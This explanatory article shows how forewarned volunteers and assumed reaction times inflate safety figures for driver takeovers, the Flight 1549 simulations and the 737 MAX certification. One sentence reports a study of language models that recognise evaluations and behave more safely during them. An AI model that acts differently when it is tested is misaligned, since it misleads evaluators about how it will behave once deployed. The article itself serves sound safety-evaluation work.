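# How forewarned operators and idealised reaction times inflate the measured safety of AI systems

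## What a safety test with a human operator measures

Many automated systems depend on a person to catch their failures. A car on the motorway may keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead while the driver watches the road, ready to brake. An autopilot flies most of an airline flight while two pilots monitor it. Software marks suspicious patches on a scan, and a radiologist interprets them. An AI agent (a language-model program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) may pause for its user's approval before it deletes files or sends a payment.

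For systems like these, the machine's own failure rate is a poor measure of safety. Regulators and buyers want to know how often harm occurs when machine and person work together, before the system goes into wide use. Testers therefore put people in front of the system, make it fail, and count how often those people prevent harm. Where that is too slow or too dangerous, testers run a computer simulation with a mathematical model of the person.

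Tests with human participants and tests with simulated operators can both overstate a system's safety. Participants usually know they are being tested and often know roughly what will go wrong. The programmer sets a simulated operator's reaction time. Neither is much like a driver forty minutes into a dull commute. Depending on the situation, the error can be negligible or can make a system that fails most of the time seem to fail rarely. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how large the error is in a given situation.

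### The machine, the operator and the event

The *operator* is the person who supervises, uses or takes over from the automated system, such as a driver, a pilot, a clinician or the user of an AI agent. The *event* is the situation that requires the operator to act, such as a stopped lorry the car's sensors have missed or a destructive command an agent is about to run. A *takeover* is the moment when the operator takes back control from the automated system.

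Safety depends on the combination of machine, operator and events. The same car with the same software does better with an alert driver than with a sleepy one, and the same driver does better when trouble develops slowly. A test result therefore holds for the machine, operators and events tested. Applying it to real use assumes that *deployment conditions* are similar, meaning the workload, duration, failure rate, information and type of operator found when the system is in use. The failure rate is the hardest of these to reproduce. The *base rate*, which is the share of cases or hours in which a failure or target occurs, is often so low that volunteers could sit for weeks and see nothing. Experimenters therefore put several failures into an hour, and after the second one the volunteers have a fair idea that more are coming.

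Much of the research on takeovers in cars comes from simulators. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that a simulator lets researchers set the timing of the takeover request (the signal for the driver to resume control), the traffic density, the urgency, the interface and whatever else the driver is doing at the time. Researchers can also simulate severe emergencies without hurting anyone. But simulators are less realistic than real driving, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review of takeover studies, cites evidence that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

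On a test track, the operator is in a real vehicle with real brakes, usually facing a foam car or a dummy, so the physics is right. But the operator has signed a consent form, travelled to a closed site and sat through a briefing, and most people in that position expect something to happen.

In a supervised trial, the system does real work, on public roads or in a working clinic, while trained staff monitor it. Safety-relevant events occur at their natural rate, so a trial may need a very large number of hours to record a few of them. The staff may also be better trained, better rested and more closely managed than the customers who will eventually use the system.

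A computer simulation replaces the operator with a *response model*, which is a rule (such as "brake after 0.7 seconds") or a probability distribution. The simulation can run a million events overnight, which no test with people can do. A *reference driver* is a related mathematical model of a human driver, against which an assessor judges an automated vehicle.

### Foreknowledge and idealised responses

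*Foreknowledge* is anything an operator in a test knows about the coming event that an operator in real use would not know: that it will happen, when, what it is, how often it occurs, or what to do. It changes how real people behave. A driver who is waiting for a hazard brakes sooner, and a pilot who has just heard a description of the failure spends less time working out what it is. The reaction times measured in such a test may be accurate, but only for forewarned people.

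An *idealised response* is an assumed operator response that is faster, more uniform or more certain than responses measured in real use. It is written into the simulation or the pass criterion rather than observed in a volunteer, and it is easier to overlook in a pass criterion. For example, a standard that accepts any warning that sounds two seconds before the last moment to brake relies on the assumption that drivers respond within two seconds, whether or not its drafters recognised this.

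The two errors also need different corrections. To remove the effect of foreknowledge, researchers have to rerun the test with operators who do not expect the event. This is called a *surprise trial*. Normally only the first event of its kind that a person meets can be a surprise, so each volunteer yields one data point and the method is expensive. An analyst can correct an idealised response without a new trial, by replacing it with a measured distribution and rerunning the model, provided that such a distribution exists. The two errors can also combine. A model that takes its response times from a study of forewarned volunteers looks empirical but still includes the effect of foreknowledge.

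A test can also make a system look less safe than it is. People in a simulator know that nobody can die there, and some may take less care than they would on a road. We need evidence in each case to tell whether a test overstates or understates safety, although the worry here is mostly about overstatement.

When an AI model recognises a test and behaves more safely because of it, the problem is different, since the model's behaviour changes and not the operator's. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect across a range of language models.

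### The basic formula

Whether an operator's action comes in time depends on two durations. *Response time* runs from the first sign that action is needed to the start of the operator's action. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) divides it into a perception phase, in which the driver becomes aware of an accident ahead or of the car's warning, and a reaction phase, in which the driver responds (in that experiment, by pulling a trigger behind the steering wheel). *Available time* is the longest response time that still prevents the harm in a given event.

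For a single event, the chance that the operator prevents the harm is

P(harm prevented) = P(operator notices and decides to act) × P(response time < available time)

where the second probability applies to operators who do act. The safety figure for the whole system is the average of this product over all the events, each weighted by how often it occurs.

Averaging the rates of noticing and of acting in time across events before multiplying them can overstate how often operators prevent harm. Suppose half of all events are sudden and glaring, so 99% of operators notice them, but only 50% of those who notice act in time. The other half are slow and subtle, so 50% notice and 99% of those act in time. Operators then prevent the harm in 49.5% of events of either kind. An analyst who averages each rate separately gets 74.5% for both, multiplies them, and reports 55.5%.

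Nuclear engineers have used a fuller version of this for some time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment*, a method for estimating how often plant operators fail at a required action, gives the failure probability as

P = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>)

Here P<sub>c</sub> is the probability of a cognitive failure when there is enough time, and P<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. The probability of success is (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>), the same product as above. The method concerns control-room crews who have written procedures and typically have minutes rather than seconds to act. The same arithmetic works for cars and AI agents, though the method's numbers do not apply to them.

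The NRC's "time required" runs until the plant has reached the condition that counts as success, and the NRC warns analysts against ending the measurement when someone first opens a valve. The simpler formula ends it when the operator acts and subtracts the time the machine needs to respond, such as a car's braking time, from the available time. Either method works as long as the analyst counts the machine's time exactly once.

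The other difference is that P<sub>c</sub> covers not only noticing and deciding but also misunderstanding the situation, carrying out the action badly, and failures of coordination between teams. The simpler formula leaves out, for example, the driver who responds promptly by swerving into an occupied lane. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* cites earlier research in which takeover time alone did not characterise takeover safety, because mental load and understanding of the situation also affected how well drivers took over. The product is therefore better read as an upper limit on safety than as an estimate of it.

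How quickly operators respond and how often they fail to act need separate evidence. In an older NRC simulator study, nuclear operators generally responded within the limits of a draft design standard, ANSI-N660. But the limited data on omissions, where operators failed to take a required action, gave an error rate above 5%. The response times alone would have suggested that the operators were performing well. The researchers rightly planned to compare the simulator data with field data on similar malfunctions before extrapolating to real plants.

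Foreknowledge can distort both factors, because forewarned operators are more likely to notice an event and respond sooner when they do. It can also affect the weights, if the test contains a different mix of events from real use. An idealised response typically sets the first factor to 1 and replaces the spread of response times with a single number. The *inflation factor* is the failure rate under deployment conditions divided by the failure rate measured in the test. If 1 event in 100 ends badly in the test and 1 in 10 does in real use, the inflation factor is 10.

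### A car and an obstacle

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and can brake at 7 m/s². An obstacle comes into view 75 m ahead. The automation does not react, so the driver has to.

Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which here is 625/14, or about 44.6 m. That leaves 30.4 m for the driver to respond in. At 25 m/s, the car covers that distance in about 1.21 s, which is the available time.

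A driver who responds in 0.7 s travels 17.5 m before braking and stops with about 13 m to spare. A driver who responds in 1.5 s travels 37.5 m before braking. That leaves only 37.5 m to brake in, so the car hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s (36 km/h), which is a serious crash.

Real drivers vary, of course. Their brake response times bunch around a typical value with a long tail of slow ones, and *Real-Time Estimation of the Distribution of Brake Response Times* (2014) cites several studies in which a lognormal distribution fitted well. In a lognormal distribution the logarithm of the response time follows the ordinary bell curve. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.35, which is an assumption, and means that about two-thirds of responses fall between 0.7 and 1.4 times the median. The probability of responding too late is then

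P(too late) = 1 − Φ( ln(A/m) / 0.35 )

where A is the available time, m is the median response time and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

Suppose the drivers in the test know about the obstacle and have a median reaction time of 0.7 s, while the drivers on the road are surprised by it and have a median of 1.5 s. If we assume for now that every driver eventually notices the obstacle, the forewarned drivers fail in about 6% of events and the surprised drivers in about 73%. The inflation factor is about 12.6.

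If a simulation in which every driver responds in exactly 0.7 s replaces the forewarned drivers, it produces no failures. The inflation factor is then undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero, and running the simulation another million times would give the same result.

### Time margin and tail

Move the obstacle and the result changes completely, with the same drivers.

| Distance to obstacle | Available time | Failures, median 0.7 s | Failures, median 1.5 s | Inflation factor |
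|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 m | 0.5 s | 83% | 99.9% | 1.2 |
| 75 m | 1.21 s | 5.8% | 73% | 12.6 |
| 95 m | 2 s | 0.14% | 21% | about 150 |
| 120 m | 3 s | 0.002% | 2.4% | about 1,500 |
| 170 m | 5 s | about 1 in 100 million | 0.03% | about 30,000 |

Forewarning distorts the measured crash rate most at intermediate distances, where the available time falls between the response times of forewarned drivers and those of surprised ones. At 57 m almost everyone crashes, and forewarning barely helps. Both groups crash in under 0.1% of events at 170 m, so for most purposes an experimenter could tell the volunteers everything and still get a usable result.

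The inflation factor in the last column is only informative alongside the test failure rate it multiplies. The factor keeps rising as failures become rarer, because the test failure rate in the denominator shrinks faster than the real one in the numerator. A factor of 30,000 on a rate of 1 in 100 million is less alarming than a factor of 12.6 on a rate of 6%. Values far out in the tail also depend heavily on the lognormal shape being right, which no experiment with a few dozen volunteers can check.

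A comfortable time margin also doesn't help operators who never notice the hazard. Suppose 5% of real drivers fail to see the obstacle at all. They still hit it when given five seconds, so the real failure rate is about 5% instead of 0.03%. If forewarning means that every driver in the test sees the obstacle, the test misses nearly all of the real risk. For a clinician reading scans at leisure, or a user reviewing an agent's proposed action, noticing the problem probably matters more than reacting quickly.

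The share of operators who respond too late can change even when the median response time does not. With a median of 0.7 s and an available time of 1.21 s, about 0.3% of drivers respond too late if the log standard deviation is 0.2, and about 13.5% do if it is 0.5. A test that reported only the median would give the same result for both groups. According to the NRC, most real crews' completion times cluster around a central value, but a small number of crews need much more time, and the overlap between the tails of time required and time available can change the result significantly.

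Averages are also a poor guide because they hide how much response times vary. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour* classes a takeover as unsafe when it takes longer than the average response to an unexpected event. That threshold may be adequate for sorting data, but it would be unsafe as a design allowance. With the spread assumed above, about 43% of operators would respond too late if a system gave them exactly the average response time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* observes that most reporting on takeovers still relies on means. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of work on nuclear plants, where analysts typically reduce the time required to a single figure and so can hide the risk from differences between crews and conditions.

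Two points on the distribution of completion times tell an analyst much more than one. In an illustration from the NRC, half the crews finish a task within 30 minutes and 95% within 40. If the times are lognormal, their log standard deviation is about 0.17. With 45 minutes available, about 1% of crews would be late. An analyst who had only the 30-minute median would see a 15-minute margin and no cause for concern.

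Borrowing an average takeover time from the literature is riskier still. Across the experiments in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, mean takeover times range from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with an overall average of 2.72 s. Drivers generally respond faster in urgent scenarios and tend to respond more slowly during demanding side tasks. Studies can also start timing at different events. Many drivers of Level 2 cars, in which the automation steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching, step in without any takeover request. The naturalistic study therefore times the driver's first action relative to when the log shows the automation disengaging. This is not a response time, so averaging it with response times would mean very little.

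The available time also varies, because obstacles do not all appear at 75 m. The NRC has funded work by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on how to estimate the chance that an operator needs more time than is available before the undesired consequences occur. According to the NRC's own guidance, using a single value for the available time underestimates P<sub>t</sub>. If the available time in the car example has a lognormal spread of 0.35 around the same 1.21 s, the forewarned drivers fail in about 13% of events instead of 6%. The surprised drivers' failure rate falls from 73% to about 67%, because some of them now have enough time to react. Although the drivers' reaction times are unchanged, the inflation factor drops from 12.6 to about 5.

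## How expecting an event speeds up drivers

In the braking example, the median response time was 0.7 s for forewarned drivers and 1.5 s for surprised drivers. Green's review of brake response times, *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), supports both values, at least on a first reading. Summala, a traffic psychologist, objected to the larger value that same year, with some justification. Newer evidence on automated cars shows that drivers are slowest, and most likely to do nothing, the first time the automation fails. Many experiments average responses to that first failure with responses to later ones.

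### What a forewarned driver has already done

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, divide a takeover into stages. The driver perceives a signal, makes sense of it, chooses a response, gets hands and feet into position, and finally steers or brakes. A driver who expects the event can finish some of these stages before it begins.

Expecting an event affects where a driver looks. According to *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), what people attend to depends on how conspicuous it is, how much effort it takes to look there, whether they expect to learn anything, and how serious it would be to miss it. A volunteer who has heard that an obstacle will appear has much more reason to watch the road ahead than a commuter who has seen nothing unusual for forty minutes, and who may be looking at a phone when the obstacle comes into view.

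A forewarned driver also needs less evidence before braking. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers brake once they think the odds are 99 to 1 that braking is necessary. A volunteer who starts at even odds, because the experimenter has led them to expect an obstacle, needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 99. A commuter who starts at 1 to 10,000 needs evidence that multiplies them by 990,000. If every tenth of a second of looking multiplies the odds by the same factor, the commuter takes three times as long to decide. Real drivers don't calculate odds, and an obstacle provides evidence faster as it gets closer and fills more of the windscreen, so the true ratio is probably smaller in an emergency. However, braking unnecessarily does little harm on an empty test track but may cause a crash when a lorry is close behind, which gives the commuter another reason to wait.

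A volunteer who knows that the experiment is about braking only has to decide when to brake, whereas a surprised driver must also decide whether to brake, swerve or let the car respond. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, cite pooled results in which recognising the need to act and deciding what to do took 0.45 s on average, with 96% of values between 0.22 and 0.58 s. Moving the foot from the accelerator to the brake usually takes another 0.15 to 0.3 s. A driver whose foot is already over the brake saves most of that time.

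### Green's three values

Green grouped the published measurements by what the drivers expected. Drivers who knew when and where the signal would come detected it and moved a foot to the brake in about 0.70 to 0.75 s. They took about 1.25 s to respond to signals that were unexpected but common, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and roughly 1.5 s to respond to surprises, such as an object suddenly moving into the car's path. Green concluded that expectation mattered more than any other variable and changed response times by a factor of 2.

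Summala agreed with Green that no single brake response time fits every situation, but argued that Green's values still covered too many situations and took too little account of urgency. Drivers close to the stop line when a traffic light turns yellow have a median response time below 1.0 s, not 1.25 s. On real roads, unalerted drivers about 4 s from hitting an obstacle braked after 1.0 to 1.3 s on average, depending on the site.

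Differences in motivation explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues explain that Summala distinguishes drivers' ability to respond quickly from their motivation to do so. People who have plenty of time to respond tend to use it, so a slow response to a surprise that poses no immediate danger is weak evidence of how quickly the same person would brake in an emergency.

A later German review, which Paula and colleagues summarise, drew on 160 sources and put braking response times at about 0.7 s when drivers strongly expect to have to react and 1.0 to 1.5 s when the event surprises them. Urgency typically changed response times by 0.2 to 0.3 s.

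Green's ranking and value for fully expected signals still hold after Summala's objection, but 1.5 s can no longer serve as a constant for every surprise. On Summala's figures, surprise in an urgent situation makes the response roughly 40% to 80% longer, rather than doubling it. That is still a large effect when there is little time to respond. With a median response time of 1.0 to 1.3 s, the surprised drivers in the braking example would fail in about 29% to 58% of events instead of 73%, compared with 6% for forewarned drivers.

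### The first automation failure and the ones after it

All of those figures come from people driving the car themselves. Someone in an automated car also has to work out that the car is not going to act, and this seems to take most of the extra time.

Rossi, Gastaldi and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative simulator study of reaction times to yellow traffic light*, tested 33 students at the University of Padua, aged 21 to 29, in a simulated automated car. The car drove at up to 70 km/h through 21 junctions with traffic lights. At three of these, at random points after the sixth, the light turned yellow and the car carried on, so that it would cross on red unless the student braked. The students had already spent about fifteen minutes in automated mode, including some risky situations, and the experimenters had told them to step in whenever they thought a situation was critical. They knew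 they might have to act, but not that the car would ignore a traffic light.

| | First failure | Second failure | Third failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response time, 14 students who braked every time | 3.52 s | 2.75 s | 2.55 s |
| 85th percentile, same students | 5.01 s | 3.57 s | 3.29 s |
| Slowest response, same students | 5.73 s | 4.26 s | 3.81 s |
| Students with a recorded braking response, out of 33 | 15 | 27 | 27 |

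The 14 students who braked every time were on average almost a second faster at the third failure than at the first, the only statistically significant difference between any two failures. The slow response times fell by even more than the mean. An allowance of 4 s would have been enough for all 14 students at the third failure but too short for at least two at the first.

The bottom row of the table matters more for safety. Five students never intervened, and all five said afterwards that they had trusted the car so much that they saw no need to. Another 13 have no recorded response at the first failure. If those 13 did not brake, as the paper implies, 18 of the 33 students (55%) failed to act the first time, compared with 6 of 33 (18%) each time after that. Testing only practised students would then have underestimated the rate of inaction at a first failure by a factor of three.

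Getting used to the simulator's brake pedal probably explains little of the students' improvement. In a companion experiment, 24 people drove manually towards 32 yellow lights each, and their response times did not change significantly with repetition. Those drivers knew beforehand that they would pass through a long series of junctions, so even their first yellow light was hardly a surprise. Repetition appears to help when the event was unexpected at first, which is what we should see if expecting an event is what makes drivers faster.

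However, the 3.52 s should not be used directly in a model of emergency braking, because it includes time drivers spent waiting to see what the car would do. Rossi and colleagues started the clock when the light turned yellow, and a car that is about to slow down at first behaves exactly like one that isn't. Manual drivers in similar conditions, who had nothing to wait for, averaged 1.78 s.

A meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues gives a similar figure for the effect of experience from a larger body of evidence, 129 studies with 520 mean takeover times from 4,556 participants. In studies that compared a first takeover with a second, drivers were on average 1.00 s faster the second time. They were 0.54 s faster when they could anticipate the request, for example because requests came at regular intervals or the traffic made the event predictable, although no more than five studies support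 that number. The result for repeated takeovers comes from comparisons within studies, because the wider statistical analysis did not include previous takeovers among its 18 variables. The meta-analysis also describes a 2018 model by Gold, Happee and Bengler, who found that repetition predicted takeover time across six simulator experiments. All six used the same scenario, in which two crashed vehicles blocked the lane.

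### How averaging hides the first response

Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people in more than one condition to get more data from each participant. Green had noticed the same practice in research on manual braking.

The cost is easy to calculate. Let f₁ be the share of drivers who fail to act at their first event, and f₂ the share who fail at each later one. A study that gives everyone n events and averages the results will report

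average failure rate = (f₁ + (n − 1) × f₂) / n

With the Padua figures of 55% for the first event and 18% for later ones, three events per person average 30%. Ten events would average about 22% if the later rate stayed the same. Adding more events per person makes the estimate more precise but moves it further from the first-failure rate.

Mean response times also leave out drivers who never respond. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes the averages too low. In Padua, the first failure produced only 15 of the 69 recorded responses because so few students braked. The mean of all 69 is about 3.06 s, compared with 3.55 s for those 15. Neither mean accounts for the 18 students who did not respond.

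Whether to measure a driver's first response or a practised one depends on how often drivers face the event. If a car hands back control at the end of every motorway journey, a regular user will soon have taken over dozens of times, so the practised response is the relevant one. But a silent failure, in which the car fails to detect a stationary lorry and gives no warning, may happen to a driver once or never, so nearly every response to one on the road is a first response.

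### Hands off the wheel, and the wrong pedal

Automation changes where drivers keep their hands as well as what they expect. Paula and colleagues put 32 people in a simulator with partial (Level 2) automation. The car drove faultlessly for almost 9 km of country road, then ran wide in a bend and crossed the centre line, with an oncoming car 2.75 s from collision. The researchers had copied this behaviour, including the lack of warning before the car crossed the line, from test drives with production cars.

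One driver had been overriding the system throughout and took the bend manually. The other 31 all ended up in the oncoming lane, where they spent 1.91 s on average. When the car crossed the line, 29 of them had their hands on or between their knees. The drivers took 0.37 s on average to begin moving a hand, and another 0.44 s to reach the wheel and start turning it. Paula and colleagues call this second interval the hands-on time. A driver who was expecting trouble would probably have had their hands on the wheel already and avoided the 0.44 s delay, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 11 m.

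The study gives a total steering reaction time of 1.18 to 1.74 s, compared with the 0.6 to 1.2 s that accident investigators had previously used. This total includes the 0.59 to 0.71 s that drivers spent turning the wheel towards its largest angle, so the response time as defined here, up to the start of the action, averaged only about 0.8 s. The ends of the range are sums of the ends of confidence intervals for averages, so they show uncertainty about the typical driver, not how slow a driver a designer should allow for. The volunteers were attentive, fairly young and facing an obvious danger, and the study was designed to measure the best case.

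In another scenario, the same people experienced false emergency braking. The car ahead moved into a turning lane, and the automation mistook it for an obstacle and braked hard while a truck followed close behind. The only way to override the braking was to press the accelerator, which seven of the 32 people did before the car stopped. Of the other 25, seven pressed the brake, nine rested a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and nine did nothing.

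The main difficulty was that accelerating is a strange response to a collision warning, and nobody had that response ready. Noticing was less of a problem, since 26 people said the warning had alerted them to the need to act. Even the seven who accelerated took 0.82 s to start moving a foot and another 1.09 s to press the pedal, and five of them hesitated on the way. However, a driver who hears a collision warning and can't see its cause may be wise to let the car brake.

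Before the drive, half of the participants read a sheet explaining how to override the system. Only two of those 16 succeeded, compared with five of the 16 who had not read it. Paula and colleagues conclude that drivers in a critical situation react by reflex and do not remember what they have read. They may be right, but the readers also had more experience of driver assistance, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the sheet from that of experience. A complication from the Padua study also applies here, because everyone met both faults in a single uninterrupted drive, half in each order, so the second fault was no longer a driver's first automation failure. The published averages combine the two orders.

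### Test-track takeovers after half an hour

Drivers may not relax after only brief exposure to automation. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, therefore had people travel for 30 minutes on a rural test track near Gothenburg before the car they were following changed lane and revealed a stationary balloon car about 3 s ahead. The 48 participants in the final sample were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving.

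Fifteen participants used adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver. The other 33 sat in a car that seemed to drive itself, although a hidden driver controlled it from the back seat. They were free to read or use their phones, and received a takeover request either 9 s or 18 s before they would reach the balloon car.

After the request, these drivers took about 0.8 s on average to look at the instrument display and 2.7 s to put a hand on the wheel. They first looked at the road ahead after about 3 s. They switched off the automation, which required holding down two buttons for 0.6 s, after an average of 4.4 s with the late request and 5.0 s with the early one. All 48 participants then steered around the balloon car.

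The balloon car probably surprised many of the drivers, but the takeover request was less of a surprise, because the experimenters had told them to be ready for requests at any time and had let them practise switching the automation on and off. Only 17 people received the 9 s request, so even if the true crash rate after it were 16%, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no crashes. Three of the 16 drivers with the early request needed ten seconds or more to switch off the automation. Two failed to operate the buttons at the first attempt, and the third had both feet up on the seat. Pipkorn and colleagues think that with the late request these three would probably have responded too late or even crashed.

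Drivers did much worse when the car gave no takeover request. In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues (2018), which Pipkorn describes, participants supervised a nearly perfect assisted-driving system and then met the same kind of obstacle without warning, and 28% of them crashed. The drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to avoid the obstacle. Pipkorn also found that drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed as often as those who did not.

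Yet the participants in the 2018 study had some foreknowledge. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, the experimenters had told them before the drive about the system's limitations and the situations in which they would have to act. After half an hour of flawless driving, not all of them expected to act. General advice at the start of a session seems to have far less effect than a signal seconds before the event or an actual failure a few minutes earlier. A briefed participant is therefore not necessarily fully forewarned, and the absence of crashes after a takeover request is not evidence about cars that can fail without issuing one.

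The participants with adaptive cruise control had no warning either, and none of them crashed. They had been steering all along, so they had no reason to think the car would steer around the obstacle.

### Test conditions that make drivers look worse

Some experiments err in the other direction. Most simulator studies issue the takeover request when the hazard appears, typically 7 s before collision, so drivers must put down whatever they are holding and find the wheel as the danger approaches. In a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues, which Pipkorn and colleagues use for comparison, drivers who took over from automation braked or swerved two to three times as hard as manual drivers. On the Gothenburg track, where the request came before the obstacle was revealed, drivers who took over braked or swerved at most about 1.2 times as hard as the cruise-control group. The earlier request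 could plausibly explain the smaller difference, but the shortest time allowance on the track was also longer than any in the simulator, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Long takeover times can also reflect a lack of urgency. Across the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, takeovers averaged 3.95 s in situations of low urgency and 2.25 s in highly urgent ones. The 19.8 s at the top of the published range came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60 s countdown and no reason to hurry, so it overstates the time a driver needs.

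The task that the experimenter assigns also affects takeover time. Holding a device added 1.33 s to the average in the same meta-analysis. A study that makes every participant hold a tablet will therefore overestimate takeover times for a population of drivers who mostly don't, while one that bans tablets will underestimate them for drivers who do.

These errors do not reliably cancel out the effect of foreknowledge. If a simulator experiment uses late requests, compulsory tablets and six takeovers per person, the first two make it too harsh and the third makes it too lenient, and we cannot tell from its average alone which error is larger. The difference between first and later takeovers is more trustworthy than the absolute times, because any general slowness in the simulator affects both.

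## Pilots briefed before simulator tests of Flight 1549 and the 737 MAX

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators throughout their careers, which drivers almost never do. Evidence from aviation suggests that surprise still slows pilots considerably, mainly because they have to work out what has failed before they can use what they rehearsed. Much of that evidence comes from accident investigations and consists of a handful of simulator flights.

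### An immediate turn back to LaGuardia

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese soon after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines of the Airbus A320 lost almost all thrust, and the captain landed the plane on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived.

In April 2009, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) ran simulator flights in Toulouse to find out whether Flight 1549 could have glided to a runway instead of landing in the river. Airbus, the airline, the pilots' union and the French accident investigation bureau took part. The flights tested the captain's decision rather than an automated system, but they are relevant here because the simulator pilots knew things from the start that the captain had to find out in the air.

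According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the pilots had a full briefing on the manoeuvre before they attempted it. The simulator reproduced the wind, temperature, weight and flight path of the accident as closely as possible. The pilots flew 20 runs, starting just before the loss of thrust, and tried to reach either LaGuardia or New Jersey's Teterboro Airport. The investigators discarded five runs because of poor data or simulator malfunctions, which left 15.

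| Runway | Runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 15 | 8 |

All eight landings, 53% of the runs, came after an immediate turn towards the airport, which no real crew could have made. On the real flight, the captain took control about 12 seconds after the bird strike and called for the dual-engine-failure checklist 5 seconds later. Nothing in the cockpit showed how badly the birds had damaged the engines, so the first officer then spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight them, though no pilot could have succeeded. About a minute after the strike, the captain told air traffic control that he might not reach LaGuardia. He took more than another minute to rule out Teterboro as well.

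To account for this, the investigators allowed 35 seconds to recognise the loss of thrust and decide what to do. A pilot flew one run with that delay, trying to land on LaGuardia's runway 13, and did not reach it.

A single delayed run is too little to estimate how often a crew would have reached the runway after 35 seconds, or after 20. Five of the seven runs to runway 13 succeeded, so a single attempt would have failed about 29% of the time even if the delay had made no difference. (The NTSB's wording leaves unclear whether the seven include the delayed run. If they do, five of six immediate turns succeeded and the figure is about 17%.)

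Physics is better evidence than the simulator run that the delay mattered, because an aircraft without thrust cannot regain the height it loses while its pilots are thinking. Flight 1549 fell from about 3,060 feet to about 1,650 feet in 40 seconds, although it gained some speed in exchange. A delay of half a minute must therefore have reduced the chance of reaching a runway, probably by a lot, but the simulator flights did not measure by how much.

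The NTSB concluded that ditching on the river gave the people on board the best chance of survival. That conclusion doesn't depend much on the simulator run with a delayed turn. The briefing made flying to an airport look safer than it was, yet even forewarned pilots who turned at once failed to land in seven of 15 attempts, and a plane that failed to make it back to LaGuardia could have crashed in Manhattan.

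The briefing could not have distorted the result much. Because 47% of attempts in the test failed, the inflation factor can be at most about 2.1, even if every delayed attempt had failed. The obstacle at 57 m in the braking example gave a low factor for the same reason.

### Landing on water at half a degree

The same sessions also showed that the aircraft's certification assumed an idealised pilot response. The structural criteria for ditching assumed that the pilot would touch down on a path only 0.5° below the horizontal. Pilots aimed for that angle in 14 runs, and the investigators discarded two for poor data.

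In 11 of the remaining 12, the aircraft came down more steeply, at between 1.5° and 3.6°. Flight 1549 itself touched down at 3.4°. Only one pilot, an Airbus test pilot, achieved a shallow enough path, at 0.2°, and he used an unusual technique. He approached the water fast, levelled off a few feet above it using the radar altimeter, and let the aircraft slow down until it settled.

The pilots' foreknowledge makes this finding stronger. They knew they were going to ditch, had no engines to restart and no passengers to think about, and still missed the target 11 times out of 12. A crew in a real emergency is unlikely to do better. Tests with forewarned operators can therefore show that an assumption is too optimistic, but not that it is realistic.

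### Four seconds to recognise a runaway stabiliser

The Flight 1549 simulations were run after the accident and had no effect on the Airbus's design, but an assumption about pilots' response times helped determine the design of the Boeing 737 MAX.

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an airliner's tail. Tilting it, normally with an electric motor, raises or lowers the nose. On the MAX, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like older 737s. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a single faulty sensor on each aircraft triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

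Boeing expected pilots to treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a *runaway stabiliser*, a fault in which the stabiliser keeps moving when it shouldn't. To correct it, pilots hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, flip the cutout switches that disconnect the trim motor, and then adjust the stabiliser by hand. Boeing assumed that a pilot could recognise the problem and begin correcting it from memory within four seconds. But the Senate Commerce Committee pointed out in a 2020 report on aviation safety that crews at many US airlines read this procedure from a checklist.

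The four-second assumption mattered because manufacturers have to classify each possible failure by how bad its consequences could be, and if a runaway stabiliser lasts much longer than four seconds, the aircraft may be diving too fast to recover. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that certain failures count as "catastrophic" if pilots need at least 10 seconds to counter them, and that catastrophic failures require specific design safeguards. Boeing put the MCAS failure in the less severe "major" class partly because it judged that pilots could react within four seconds.

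An optimistic response time therefore did more harm here than it would in a test report. If a test overstates the safety of a finished system, a later test can correct the figure. In certification, the assumption came first and affected how much protection the engineers had to build in. The MAX entered service with an MCAS that took its data from a single sensor.

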